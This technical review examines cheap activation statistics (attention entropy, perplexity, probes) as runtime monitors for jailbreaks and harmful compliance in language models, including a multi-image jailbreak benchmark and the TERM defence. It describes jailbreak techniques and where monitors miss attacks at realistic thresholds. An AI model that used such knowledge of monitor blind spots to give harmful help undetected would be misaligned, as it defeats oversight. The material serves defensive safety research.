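# Attention Entropy and Other Cheap Activation Statistics as Runtime Monitors for Harmful Compliance

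## What these monitors measure and how they are scored

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes a very large set of intermediate numbers called activations. Most of these are discarded after use, but whoever runs the model can save some and apply a fixed formula to reduce them to an aggregate statistic, a single number such as an average or an entropy.

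The question is whether an aggregate statistic can show, during a response, that the model is giving substantive help with a harmful request. The statistic might instead reflect other things, such as the task's difficulty, the text's format, or how far the text departs from the model's training data.

Safety training leads models to refuse most harmful requests, but people write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. A runtime monitor adds a further check while the model is answering, and can raise an alarm, stop the answer or send it for review. Typically the monitor is a second language model with its own safety training. The 2024 paper *Activation Monitoring* notes that this second model fails easily under adversarial attack and requires extra computation. It also has to learn from examples of harm that somebody has collected and labelled.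 A fixed formula applied to numbers the first model already computes would need no second model and, in principle, no labels.

### Four targets that papers often mix

"Jailbreak detection" and "harm detection" can each refer to any of four things:

- a harmful request, which asks for help with something harmful, whether or not the model gives it;
- a jailbreak attempt, which tries to get round the model's safety training;
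- harmful compliance, in which the model gives substantive help with a harmful request;
- an unusual input, which differs from the text on which somebody trained the model or calibrated the detector.

These targets overlap, but each can occur without the others. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions is harmful but contains no jailbreak, and if the model refuses, there is no compliance. A recipe in a rare language is unusual but harmless. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) gives its detector separate written criteria for two of the targets. An input counts as a jailbreak if it attempts to bypass safeguards, while a response counts as harmful only if it enables or facilitates harmful behaviour, not if it just discusses a harmful topic.

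Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven families of jailbreak against undefended models in *TERM*, their paper on a defence that uses attention entropy. On average, Llama 3.1 8B blocked the harmful objective 38% of the time and Qwen3-32B 80%. A monitor that flagged every one of those prompts would detect jailbreak attempts perfectly, but on the Qwen model about four in five of its alarms would concern attacks that had already failed.

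Dang and colleagues, in their comparison of monitoring signals, label a prompt positive if it came from a jailbreak dataset, and they note that this label does not mean the answer was unsafe. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about their detection rates in *Beyond AUROC*. They had tried to label the answers with HarmBench, a benchmark that includes a classifier for detecting specified harmful behaviours in responses. In a manual check, only 3 of 40 answers the classifier had marked as harmful met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

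Harmful compliance is hard to label even after the answer is complete. Early studies counted an attack as successful if the response did not open with a stock refusal phrase, and others reused toxicity classifiers. Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that both are poor proxies, because a response can be useless without being a refusal and a harmful answer can be polite. In one of the study's datasets, human annotators judged 73 of 330 non-refusing answers from GPT-4o mini (22%) to be successful jailbreaks. On the other dataset, the best of six automated evaluators disagreed with the human labels on about 8% of answers. Some of any runtime monitor's measured error therefore comes from errors in the labels.

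### Attention weights and their entropy

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long, called the token's hidden state. Each layer also contains attention heads. For every token, each head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, and these weights determine how much information flows from each position. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from that distribution.

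Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weights. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the weights over the N tokens available to the head, then

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where the logarithm is the natural one. Take a head with four tokens available. If it gives each a weight of 0.25, the entropy is log 4, or 1.386, the highest value possible for four tokens. If it gives weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy falls to about 0.168. Low entropy therefore means concentrated attention and high entropy means diffuse attention.

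The maximum grows with the length of the text, and for 1,000 tokens it is log 1,000, or 6.91. Researchers therefore often divide H by log N, which gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. The equal weights then score 1.0 and the concentrated weights score 0.12.

Normalised entropy can still depend on context length. A head that splits its weight evenly between two tokens has a raw entropy of 0.693 in any context, but its normalised entropy is 0.50 when four tokens are available and 0.10 when there are 1,000. Comparing long conversations with short ones can therefore produce a false signal. Dang and colleagues limit this problem by computing entropy over a bounded window of recent tokens and comparing each answer with a baseline from its own prompt.

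### What averaging removes

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, has 36 layers of 32 heads, so each token has 1,152 attention entropies. Reducing them to one number requires averaging, and the result depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the entropy calculation. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer and then takes the entropy. Dang and colleagues calculate each head's entropy first and then average.

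Two studies can both report a layer's attention entropy but compute different quantities, because one may average the entropies of the heads while the other averages their attention weights and then computes the entropy. Suppose four heads each place 0.97 of their weight on a different one of four tokens and 0.01 on each of the others. The average of their normalised entropies is 0.12. If the weights are averaged first, each token gets 0.25 and the normalised entropy is 1.0. Averaging the weights first can never give the lower value, because entropy is a concave function.

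Averaging over heads also dilutes changes that occur in only a few of them. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) traces safety-relevant signals to specialised attention heads, a handful of which can determine whether an attack succeeds. If the normalised entropy of eight heads in Qwen3-8B rose from 0.12 to the maximum of 1.0, the average over all 1,152 heads would rise by only 0.006.

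Averaging attention entropy over a whole answer also hides how it changes from token to token. In one maths solution that Li and colleagues plot, entropy is high while the model sets up the problem, drops during routine algebra and rises again when a result feeds into the next step. Some jailbroken answers begin with a disclaimer before they comply, and a mean would blend the disclaimer with the harmful content that follows. A short sliding window keeps more of the detail but is noisier.

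How well attention entropy separates harmful prompts from benign ones depends on the layer, but the choice of benign examples seems to matter at least as much. Dang and colleagues found that attention entropy separated harmful prompts from grade-school maths problems almost perfectly across many layers of Llama and Qwen models. When they replaced the maths problems with ordinary harmless instructions, many of the same layers did little better than chance.

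### Predictive entropy and perplexity

Predictive entropy uses the same formula on a different distribution. In place of a head's weights over earlier tokens, it takes the model's probabilities for the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention across tokens. Predictive entropy is the uncertainty about the next word, which is low when one continuation dominates and high when many are plausible.

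One might expect the two to rise and fall together. Li and colleagues checked this on 97,995 tokens of mathematical reasoning and found a correlation of −0.19, which means that either measure accounts for less than 4% of the variance in the other. They then split the tokens of each response at the median of both measures. These are some of the words that were common in each quarter:

| | Low attention entropy | High attention entropy |
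|---|---|---|
| Low predictive entropy | need, number, equation, because | simple, possible, divide, minus |
| High predictive entropy | Maybe, Wait, Since, First | frac, sqrt, theta, However |

At "Wait", the model could have continued in many ways (high predictive entropy) but attends to few positions (low attention entropy), and at "minus" the reverse is true. The two kinds of entropy also differ when used to select training tokens. When Li and colleagues trained a model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest attention entropy, five of eight runs collapsed. Training on the 20% with the highest predictive entropy gave an average benchmark score nearly as high as ordinary training.

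This work covers Qwen models on maths problems, mostly at one middle layer, and includes no harmful requests. It still suggests caution, because if attention entropy depends on whether a token is a connective, an operation or part of a formula, then comparing harmful prose with harmless maths partly measures differences in vocabulary.

Perplexity also comes from next-token probabilities, but it scores the text that actually appeared. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

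perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ)), for a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T.

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Perplexity depends on which tokens appear, whereas predictive entropy is computed before the next token is known. Suppose the model gives one continuation a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The predictive entropy is 0.33 whichever one follows, but the contribution to the average inside the perplexity formula is 2.30 if the unlikely one appears and 0.11 if the likely one does. Applied to a prompt, perplexity mainly measures how unusual the input is.

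### Fixed statistics and trained probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes the same activations as input and is trained on labelled examples. It is often just a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. The linear probe that Tehabsim and colleagues use as a comparison is typical. They recorded the model's hidden states on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts, fitted a logistic regression, and chose the layer by cross-validation. An average weights every head or coordinate equally, whereas a probe can put large weights on the few that carry the signal, or on ones that separate the training examples only by chance.

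Entropy is described as label-free because it has no weights to fit. This is true of the formula but less true of a working monitor, since someone must still choose a layer, set a threshold, and decide whether high or low values should trigger the alarm. Dang and colleagues examined layers by how well entropy separated known harmful prompts from benign ones. In their comparison of signals, they used training data containing both attacks and benign prompts to set the alarm direction for raw attention entropy. They also built a cumulative score from attention entropy, which caught almost no attacks when they at first assumed that higher values meant danger. A version with the direction corrected caught most of them.

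### Error rates and AUROC

A monitor produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into an alarm. Suppose people have labelled 1,100 answers and the monitor gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% (true-positive rate) |
| Benign | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% (false-positive rate) |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either. The share of a provider's alarms that are false depends on both rates and on how rare harmful cases are in its traffic.

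AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one. For example, if three harmful answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four benign answers score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful answer scores higher in nine of the twelve harmful–benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the score ranks the cases backwards. The score can then be reversed and used, but only if someone has labelled data that reveal the problem.

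A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks when its threshold is set to flag few benign prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's hidden states with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. Against one family of suffix attacks on Llama 2 7B, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942. At a threshold that flagged 5.4% of benign prompts, it caught 11.4% of the attacks. At a slightly lower threshold that flagged 7.6% of benign prompts, it caught all of them. The attacks scored higher than most benign prompts, but most fell just below the first threshold. When the team aimed for 1% false positives, none of the four detectors that use model internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average over twelve families, although mean AUROC went as high as 0.962. All four models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to larger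 models.

The threshold is also a problem because it comes from a particular sample of benign text. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions, but it flagged 12% to 27% of prompts from real users, depending on the model.

AUROC also does not show why a ranking works. On the jailbreak benchmarks in *Just Ask Jev* (2026), response length alone reached a median AUROC of 0.908, presumably because refusals tend to be short. Length does not measure harm, and a runtime monitor does not have the final length. Similarly, a perplexity filter tested by Tehabsim and colleagues ranked the same suffix attacks perfectly on three of four models, but its mean AUROC over all twelve attack families was between 0.52 and 0.60. The filter is very good at detecting strange text, but most of those attacks evidently did not look strange enough for it to detect.

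### What "cheap" means in practice

Ordinary generation already computes hidden states and next-token probabilities at every step, so reading them adds almost no overhead. Storing attention weights takes much more memory because each head has a weight for every pair of positions. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, 32 heads at two bytes per weight take about a gigabyte for a single layer, and the total grows with the square of the prompt length.

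Modern systems avoid writing this matrix to memory. They use fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which are GPU programs that compute the matrix in small tiles and discard each tile after using it. The output is exact, but the weights are no longer available for a monitor to read.

The simplest remedy is to switch to "eager" attention, which does store the matrix. The overhead varies a good deal. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter image-and-text model with 3,328 image tokens. Eager attention used 34.59 GiB of memory and took 4.86 seconds per sample, while a fused method that recomputed only the rows it needed used 16.01 GiB and took 2.31 seconds. In *VisConf* (2026), which tested a 3-billion-parameter model, eager attention barely changed the running time with 8 or 16 candidate answers per prompt but increased it by 18% with 32.

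For entropy there is a better way. Let sⱼ be the raw score that a head gives to token j before turning scores into weights. The weight is then pⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/Σ exp(s), so log pⱼ equals sⱼ minus log Σ exp(s). Substituting this into the definition of entropy gives

H = log Σ exp(sⱼ) − Σ pⱼsⱼ.

*Token Radius Attention for Efficient Video Generation* (2026) uses this identity because a fused kernel can accumulate both terms as it processes the tiles. For the concentrated head from earlier, the identity gives the same entropy as before. Scores of log 97, 0, 0 and 0 produce the weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first term is log 100, or 4.605, the second is 0.97 × 4.575, or 4.437, and the difference is 0.168.

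Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, built such a kernel to detect unsupported claims in answers. Collecting the attention statistics of five published detectors from every head and layer of Qwen3-8B made one pass take 16% longer at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% longer at 35,000. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the increase at 2,000 tokens was about 170%, largely because of fixed overhead in the surrounding Python code. Entropy is among the statistics that take the least computation in their scheme. Sink rates need a second pass over the scores because they require the total weight that each token receives from all later ones.

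The kernel by Volodichev and colleagues processes a finished answer in one call, but a runtime monitor has to work token by token. This takes less memory at each step, because each new token adds only one row of attention weights per head, rather than a whole matrix. At a length of 4,096 tokens, that is about 256 KiB per layer. Volodichev and colleagues note that their method could extend to a kernel for generation, but they have not written one.

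Dang and colleagues monitor a single layer during generation. On one A100 graphics card, Llama 3.1 8B kept 94.3% of its undefended speed when running their entropy monitor and the intervention it controls. Both speeds were measured in the same research set-up, so a provider whose servers process many requests in one batch with specialised kernels would have to measure the slowdown again.

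## Attention entropy in answers to multi-image requests

A user can split a harmful request across several images and text so that no single picture or sentence reveals it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, tested 19 models on such requests and measured attention entropy in four of them. When those four complied, their attention was on average more concentrated than when they gave a safe answer. The labels describe the models' answers, not just the users' requests, so the result bears directly on harmful compliance.

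### Harm spread over several images

The benchmark, MIR-SafetyBench, has 2,676 requests with two to four images each, in nine types. In one type, two images show the start and end of a harmful process and the text asks what happened in between. In another, the images are tiles of one harmful picture, which the model has to put back together. A third type asks the model to apply the same technique to a harmless subject and a harmful one.

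Chen and colleagues started from 600 plainly harmful questions, 100 for each of six categories such as violence and privacy. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrote each question as neutral-sounding text plus descriptions of images, and an image generator drew the pictures. A small multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then answered the text and images together. A request entered the benchmark only if the HarmBench classifier labelled that answer harmful and DeepSeek-R1 judged that the text was neutral and the request kept its original intent. Every request had therefore already drawn a harmful answer from one small open-weight model, which probably raises the success rate on related models.

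Models gave harmful answers to between 15% (GPT-5.1) and 88% (GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking) of requests. Two older models designed for single images complied with 46% and 61%, less than any of the open-weight models that can handle several images (71% to 88%). The paper's title refers to the explanation that a model has to solve the puzzle before it can give harmful help. The strongest closed models don't follow this pattern, presumably because they solve the puzzle and then refuse.

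Splitting the request across images also made harmful answers much more common for the same underlying questions. Chen and colleagues made single-image versions of 546 of the seed questions. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 19% of the single-image versions and 65% of the multi-image ones. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did so for 37% and 82%.

### A map of entropy differences

The four models in the entropy analysis are open-weight and have between 3 and 16 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and MiniCPM-o 2.6 are chat models. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking are reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before the final answer.

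For each answer token and each layer, Chen and colleagues calculated the entropy of every head and averaged over the heads. They cut each answer into a fixed number of consecutive segments of roughly equal length and took the mean entropy within each segment. Then they averaged over all safe answers, did the same for all unsafe answers, and subtracted:

Δ(layer, segment) = mean entropy of safe answers − mean entropy of unsafe answers.

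The result is a heatmap with one cell for each combination of layer and segment. Each cell shows the mean attention entropy of the safe answers minus that of the unsafe answers, so a positive value means that attention was more diffuse in the safe answers. For example, if safe answers average 3.1 at layer 20 in the first segment and unsafe answers average 2.9, the cell has the value 0.2.

With several images, the maps for both chat models had large positive regions across many layers. In the two reasoning models, the effect was concentrated in the early segments, which correspond roughly to the chain of thought. With a single image, none of the four maps had a clear structure.

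In the reasoning models, the gap appeared before the final answer, which was the only text Chen and colleagues used to judge safety. If the gap were reliable in individual cases, a provider could use it in a runtime monitor to stop the answer before the user saw any of it.

The empty single-image maps are harder to interpret because they may rest on fewer answers. If the GLM map used the 546 single-image requests, 60% of which drew harmful answers, it compared about 217 safe answers with 329 unsafe ones. The multi-image map compared up to 331 safe answers with up to 2,345 unsafe ones. If entropies were equally spread in both settings, the single-image differences would be about 1.5 times as noisy, which could hide a faint pattern but probably not a strong one.

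The labels, which came from the HarmBench classifier, may also be unreliable. Tehabsim and colleagues found that few of the answers this classifier marked as harmful in their own data met a stricter standard, and Chen and colleagues checked only samples of their benchmark by hand. Random labelling errors would shrink a real gap, but systematic errors could create a false one, for instance if the classifier tended to label any detailed, on-topic answer as harmful.

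### Length and the number of images

Chen and colleagues did not normalise the entropy, so longer texts can have higher values for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write that longer sequences intuitively lead to higher attention entropy.

To keep trivial and truncated answers out of the comparison, Chen and colleagues dropped every example whose final answer had fewer than 1,000 characters. These are the average lengths of the rest, in tokens:

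| Model | Several images: safe | Several images: unsafe | One image: safe | One image: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 811 | 639 | 492 | 475 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 478 | 438 | 394 | 427 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 2,480 | 2,487 | 1,768 | 1,887 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 1,396 | 1,376 | 707 | 829 |

The paper argues that length is unlikely to explain the entropy gaps because the two groups differ in length by at most about 20%, and not always in the same direction. This is mostly convincing. With several images, the safe answers were longer in three of the four models, which would raise their entropy, and Qwen's were 27% longer than its unsafe ones. But GLM still showed an entropy gap when its safe and unsafe answers were almost identical in length.

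A rough calculation also suggests that the effect of answer length is small. If Qwen's prompt, including its images, takes up 1,000 tokens, the maximum possible entropy averaged over a whole answer is only 0.06 higher for an 811-token answer than for a 639-token one. The difference is close to zero at the start of the answer and reaches 0.10 at the end. Answer length can therefore explain little of a gap in the early segments, which is where the reasoning models' gap appeared.

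The number of images could matter more. Each image takes up many tokens, and going from two images to four could raise the maximum entropy by up to log 2, or 0.69. If requests with more images got safe answers more often, safe and unsafe answers would differ in entropy for reasons unrelated to safety. The share of harmful answers varied with the type of request, from 69% to 80% in Qwen and from 78% to 93% in GLM. Chen and colleagues averaged across requests to reduce the influence of any particular prompt, but this does not remove a systematic difference between the requests in the two groups. A better design would sample several answers to each request and compare the safe and unsafe answers to the same request.

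### What counted as safe

"Safe" here means only that the classifier did not find the answer harmful. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the safe answers into four kinds. A correct refusal declines and says why the request is harmful. An incomplete refusal is short and generic and gives no reason. In a misunderstanding, the model misses the harmful intent and gives an irrelevant answer. In an evasion, the model recognises the intent but gives a harmless, unhelpful answer, such as general scientific background.

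| Model | Correct refusal | Incomplete refusal | Misunderstanding | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.7% | 3.9% | 23.0% | 72.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 83.0% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.9% | 0.3% | 8.5% | 90.3% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 3.8% | 0.7% | 10.1% | 85.4% |

Qwen gave about 690 safe answers, of which about five were correct refusals. The four models together gave about 33 correct refusals out of 2,290 safe answers. These counts include answers later removed by the 1,000-character rule, which must have removed most of the short refusals.

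The entropy maps therefore compare harmful answers with long evasions and misunderstandings, and show almost nothing about how attention differs between complying and refusing. That difference could be large and could even have the opposite sign. *Safety Instincts* (2025) found that predictive entropy, at least, is lower in refusals than in harmful answers to jailbreaks.

Models that refuse properly might produce quite different attention maps. Correct refusals made up 87% of safe answers from GPT-5.1 and between 69% and 74% of those from the three Gemini models. Chen and colleagues could not measure attention in these models because they had access only to an interface that returns text.

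### Overload, or a solved puzzle

Chen and colleagues propose an explanation based on cognitive load theory, a psychological theory that people have limited working memory and tend to neglect secondary goals when a task is very demanding. They suggest that a model near the limit of its ability concentrates its attention on solving the puzzle and leaves too little capacity for safety. They cite several findings in support, including that unrelated extra tasks make jailbreaks easier and that long stretches of harmless reasoning before a harmful request weaken refusals. They describe their own entropy results as correlational.

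Two of the works cited for this link between attention and load found that entropy rises under load. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (Gong and Zhang, 2024) found this in tiny transformers on a memory task, and *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found it with arithmetic problems. If low entropy in unsafe answers is a sign of overload, it is a different kind of overload from that in those experiments.

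Entropy also does not depend on where the attention goes. A head that puts 97% of its weight on a safety instruction has the same entropy as one that puts 97% on a picture, if the remaining weight is spread in the same way. Concentrated attention could therefore mean that the model is attending closely to the danger. Testing the explanation would require measuring how much weight goes to the parts of the prompt that reveal the harm, or changing the attention and checking whether the answer becomes safer.

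The make-up of the safe class suggests a simpler explanation. A model that interprets the puzzle correctly can attend to the few details it needs and write a specific answer, which the classifier then labels harmful. A model that misinterprets the puzzle, or answers from general background knowledge, has no such details to focus on. Low entropy would then indicate that the model is working on a concrete task, which is harmful only because every request in the benchmark is harmful.

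Some of the benchmark's other results fit this account. Misunderstandings made up 10% of the safe answers from Kimi's reasoning version, against 21% for its chat version, and the reasoning version complied more often (78% against 75%). Skywork-R1V3-38B differs in the same way from InternVL3-38B, the chat model that Chen and colleagues compare it with. But evasions, which make up most of the safe answers, are a problem for the simple account because they are by definition cases where the model recognised the harmful intent. Measuring entropy separately for evasions and misunderstandings would help to decide between the two explanations.

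### From a gap in means to a single answer

Even if the gap is real and related to safety, a monitor has to judge one answer at a time, and two groups can have clearly different averages while most of their members are indistinguishable. To be useful to a monitor, the gap must be large relative to the spread within each group. Cohen's d is the ratio of the gap to that spread, so a d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

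If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, d determines the AUROC. Take one random safe answer and one random unsafe answer and subtract their entropies. The difference has a mean of d standard deviations. Its own standard deviation is √2 times that of either group, because the variances of the two answers add up. The probability that the unsafe answer has the lower entropy is therefore

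AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, gives the same relation in reverse. The overlap between the two distributions is 2Φ(−d/2), a formula listed on RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R. The last column below gives the share of unsafe answers that a monitor would catch if its threshold flagged 5% of the safe ones.

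| Gap in standard deviations (d) | AUROC | Overlap | Unsafe answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 80% | 13% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 62% | 26% |

An AUROC of 0.95 would need a gap of 2.3 standard deviations.

Chen and colleagues report neither the spread of entropies within each group nor a detection score for individual answers, so their gaps could fall in any row of this table or outside it. Even a small gap can produce a clear pattern on a heatmap, because averages over many answers are precise. Qwen gave 690 safe and 1,986 unsafe answers before the length filter. With that many, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations would be about 4.5 standard errors from zero and would stand out on the map, but a monitor based on it would correctly rank a random pair of one safe and one unsafe answer only 56% of the time. The cells in a large red region are also not independent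 confirmations, since they all come from the same answers.

A monitor that combines several cells could do better than one that uses a single cell. If four cells each had a gap of 0.5 and their errors were independent, the sum would have a gap of 1.0. Neighbouring layers and segments are probably too strongly correlated for that much improvement. The monitor's developers would also have to choose the cells on one set of answers and test them on another, because the largest gaps on a map are partly due to chance.

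Attention entropy may still work on single cases. Cho, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Maps Know When to Think*, tested this on harmless image tasks with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Entropy predicted, with an AUROC of 0.870, whether step-by-step reasoning would improve the result. Under the assumptions above, that corresponds to a gap of 1.6 standard deviations. No comparable figure exists for the harmful answers in MIR-SafetyBench.

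Chen and colleagues call their work diagnostic and state that they propose no detection mechanism or safety monitor. A provider would need to change their measure to use it while an answer is being generated, because the segment boundaries depend on the answer's final length. With ten segments, the hundredth token falls in the third segment of a 400-token answer but in the first segment of a 2,000-token one. Whether a high or low value should raise the alarm may also differ for text-only jailbreaks, where Dang and colleagues had to determine this from labelled data.

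The study contains no harmless requests, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Its safe answers are failed or evasive responses to harmful puzzles, whereas most of a provider's traffic is ordinary questions that the model answers properly. If models also concentrate their attention when they solve harmless puzzles, a monitor that flags low entropy would flag a student's request to explain three circuit diagrams when the model answers it correctly.

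## Attention entropy as a trigger against text jailbreaks

TERM, the defence by Dang and colleagues, is the strongest case so far for using attention entropy at runtime. It acts when attention becomes more diffuse than it was in the prompt, whereas in the multi-image study harmful answers were associated with more concentrated attention. On Llama 3.1 8B, TERM raised the share of blocked attacks from 38% to 97%. But the defence also changes the model's computation, so this figure does not measure detection alone.

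TERM stands for Target-free Entropy-guided Residual Modulation. Many other defences push hidden states in a direction computed beforehand, for example from the difference between refusing and complying. TERM has no such target direction and only rescales what one layer adds to them.

### From entropy to intervention

Each transformer layer takes in a hidden state for every token and adds an update to it. TERM measures attention entropy at one layer and multiplies that layer's update by a number between −1 and 1. On Llama 3.1 8B it uses the 12th of 32 layers. The procedure has six steps:

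1. Before the answer starts, TERM averages the normalised entropy over all heads and over the last few tokens of the prompt. This baseline, H_base, stays fixed for the whole answer.
2. At each new token, it computes the same average over the most recent tokens, Hₜ, and takes the deviation dₜ = Hₜ − H_base − δ, where δ is a small margin for harmless increases.
3. It tracks the typical size of recent deviations, vₜ = (1 − α)vₜ₋₁ + αdₜ², and divides dₜ by √vₜ.
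4. It turns the result into an activation between 0 and 1, ηₜ = σ(κ(dₜ/√vₜ − τ)), where σ is the logistic function, τ a threshold and κ the steepness.
5. It accumulates activations over tokens, Cₜ = ρCₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)ηₜ.
6. It multiplies the layer's update at the last few positions by ωₜ = 1 − βCₜ, cut off at −1 and 1. A multiplier of 1 leaves the update alone, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it.

The reference settings are α = 0.08, κ = 20, τ = 0.3, ρ = 0.5 and β = 9. If the deviation at the first step is 0.03 and v starts at zero, v₁ is 0.08 × 0.03² and the scaled deviation is 1/√0.08, or 3.5. The activation is then practically 1 and C₁ is 0.5. The multiplier would be −3.5 without the cut-off, so the layer's update is fully reversed. The size of the first deviation cancels out in the division, so a deviation of 0.01 gives the same result. The exception is a deviation so small that a numerical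 floor on v takes over.

The size of the deviation also matters little later on. If the deviation is steady and positive, the scaled value settles at 1 and the activation stays near 1, while a steady negative deviation gives an activation of practically zero. TERM therefore responds mainly to whether attention is more diffuse than in the prompt, and much less to the size of the difference.

Accumulation also does little to delay the intervention. After a single full activation followed by none, C falls from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the corresponding multipliers are −1, −1, −0.125 and 0.44. One token with raised entropy is enough for a full reversal, which lasts one more token before fading. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing does not guarantee a weak immediate response.

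### Blocked attacks and refused questions

The attacks include role-play personas, encoded text, translations, nested fictional scenarios and GCG, which appends a computer-optimised string to the request. GPT-4o judged whether each answer blocked the harmful objective. It also judged over-refusal, the share of harmless questions that got no substantive answer, on two benchmarks of harmless questions that sound dangerous, XSTest (250 questions) and OKTest (300).

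| Model | Attacks blocked, undefended | Attacks blocked, TERM | Over-refusal, undefended | Over-refusal, TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 97.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 98.4% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% | 89.3% | 13.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.6% | 87.0% | 12.6% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% | 68.4% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.7% | 79.1% | 2.9% | 7.4% |
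| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 84.6% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

On the first three models, TERM blocked more attacks than any of seven rival defences and refused fewer harmless questions. An eighth rival, AlphaSteer, blocked more of the six attacks used to test both defences on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, but it refused several times as many XSTest questions. TERM's gains were much smaller on Qwen3 models of 8 billion parameters and above. Qwen3-8B gained less than two percentage points, although it had plenty of room for improvement.

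Some of the success on Llama may come from tuning. Dang and colleagues varied the strength, memory, threshold and window settings, and the reference values had or tied for the lowest XSTest over-refusal in every sweep. If they chose these values using the same questions they report results on, the 1.4% over-refusal rate is somewhat optimistic. It probably isn't far off, though, since over-refusal never exceeded 6% when they varied the strength, memory, scaling and threshold.

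Llama ran at 94.3% of its normal speed with TERM, but TERM lowered some models' accuracy in mathematics. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, Llama's score fell from 86.9% to 84.2% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 91.1% to 87.3%, while Gemma's hardly changed.

TERM also made the responses to some prompts worse, which the averages don't show. Of 650 attacks on Qwen3-14B, TERM stopped about 103 (15.9%) that had succeeded without it, but about 56 (8.6%) that the undefended model had blocked now succeeded. Of 550 harmless questions, the model newly answered about 9 and newly refused about 33. Both newly successful attacks and newly refused harmless questions occurred in all five Qwen3 models for which the team compared answers prompt by prompt. A monitor that only raises an alarm cannot make a refused attack succeed, though it can still miss attacks.

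### Why these are not a detector's error rates

The 97% includes attacks that Llama would have blocked without any defence, so it is not a true-positive rate. The 1.4% is also not a false-positive rate, because it leaves out harmless questions on which TERM intervened and the model answered anyway. Over-refusal also fell below its undefended level. An alarm that stops answers could not cause that drop, because it can only add refusals.

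Removing parts of TERM on Llama 3.1 8B gives some idea of what each contributes:

| Version | Attacks blocked | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Full TERM | 97.0% | 1.4% |
| No prompt baseline | 93.7% | 77.8% |
| No accumulation | 94.0% | 83.4% |
| No scaling by recent deviations | 40.9% | 4.6% |
| Update can shrink but not reverse | 41.7% | 3.3% |

The last row shows that the protection comes from reversing the layer's update. Shrinking the update, even to zero, blocked hardly more attacks than using no defence.

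The version without a baseline probably reverses the update all the time. Entropy is never negative, so if TERM subtracts only a small margin, every token counts as a rise in entropy and the multiplier stays at −1. If so, constant reversal with no monitoring blocks about 94% of attacks but also makes the model refuse most harmless questions. The baseline then switches the reversal off often enough for the model to answer harmless questions.

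The exact baseline seems to matter little. Dang and colleagues computed it over eight lengths, from the last 2 tokens of the prompt to the last 256, and each time blocked 99.0% of attacks with 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest. A constant of about the right size might work as well, but they did not try one.

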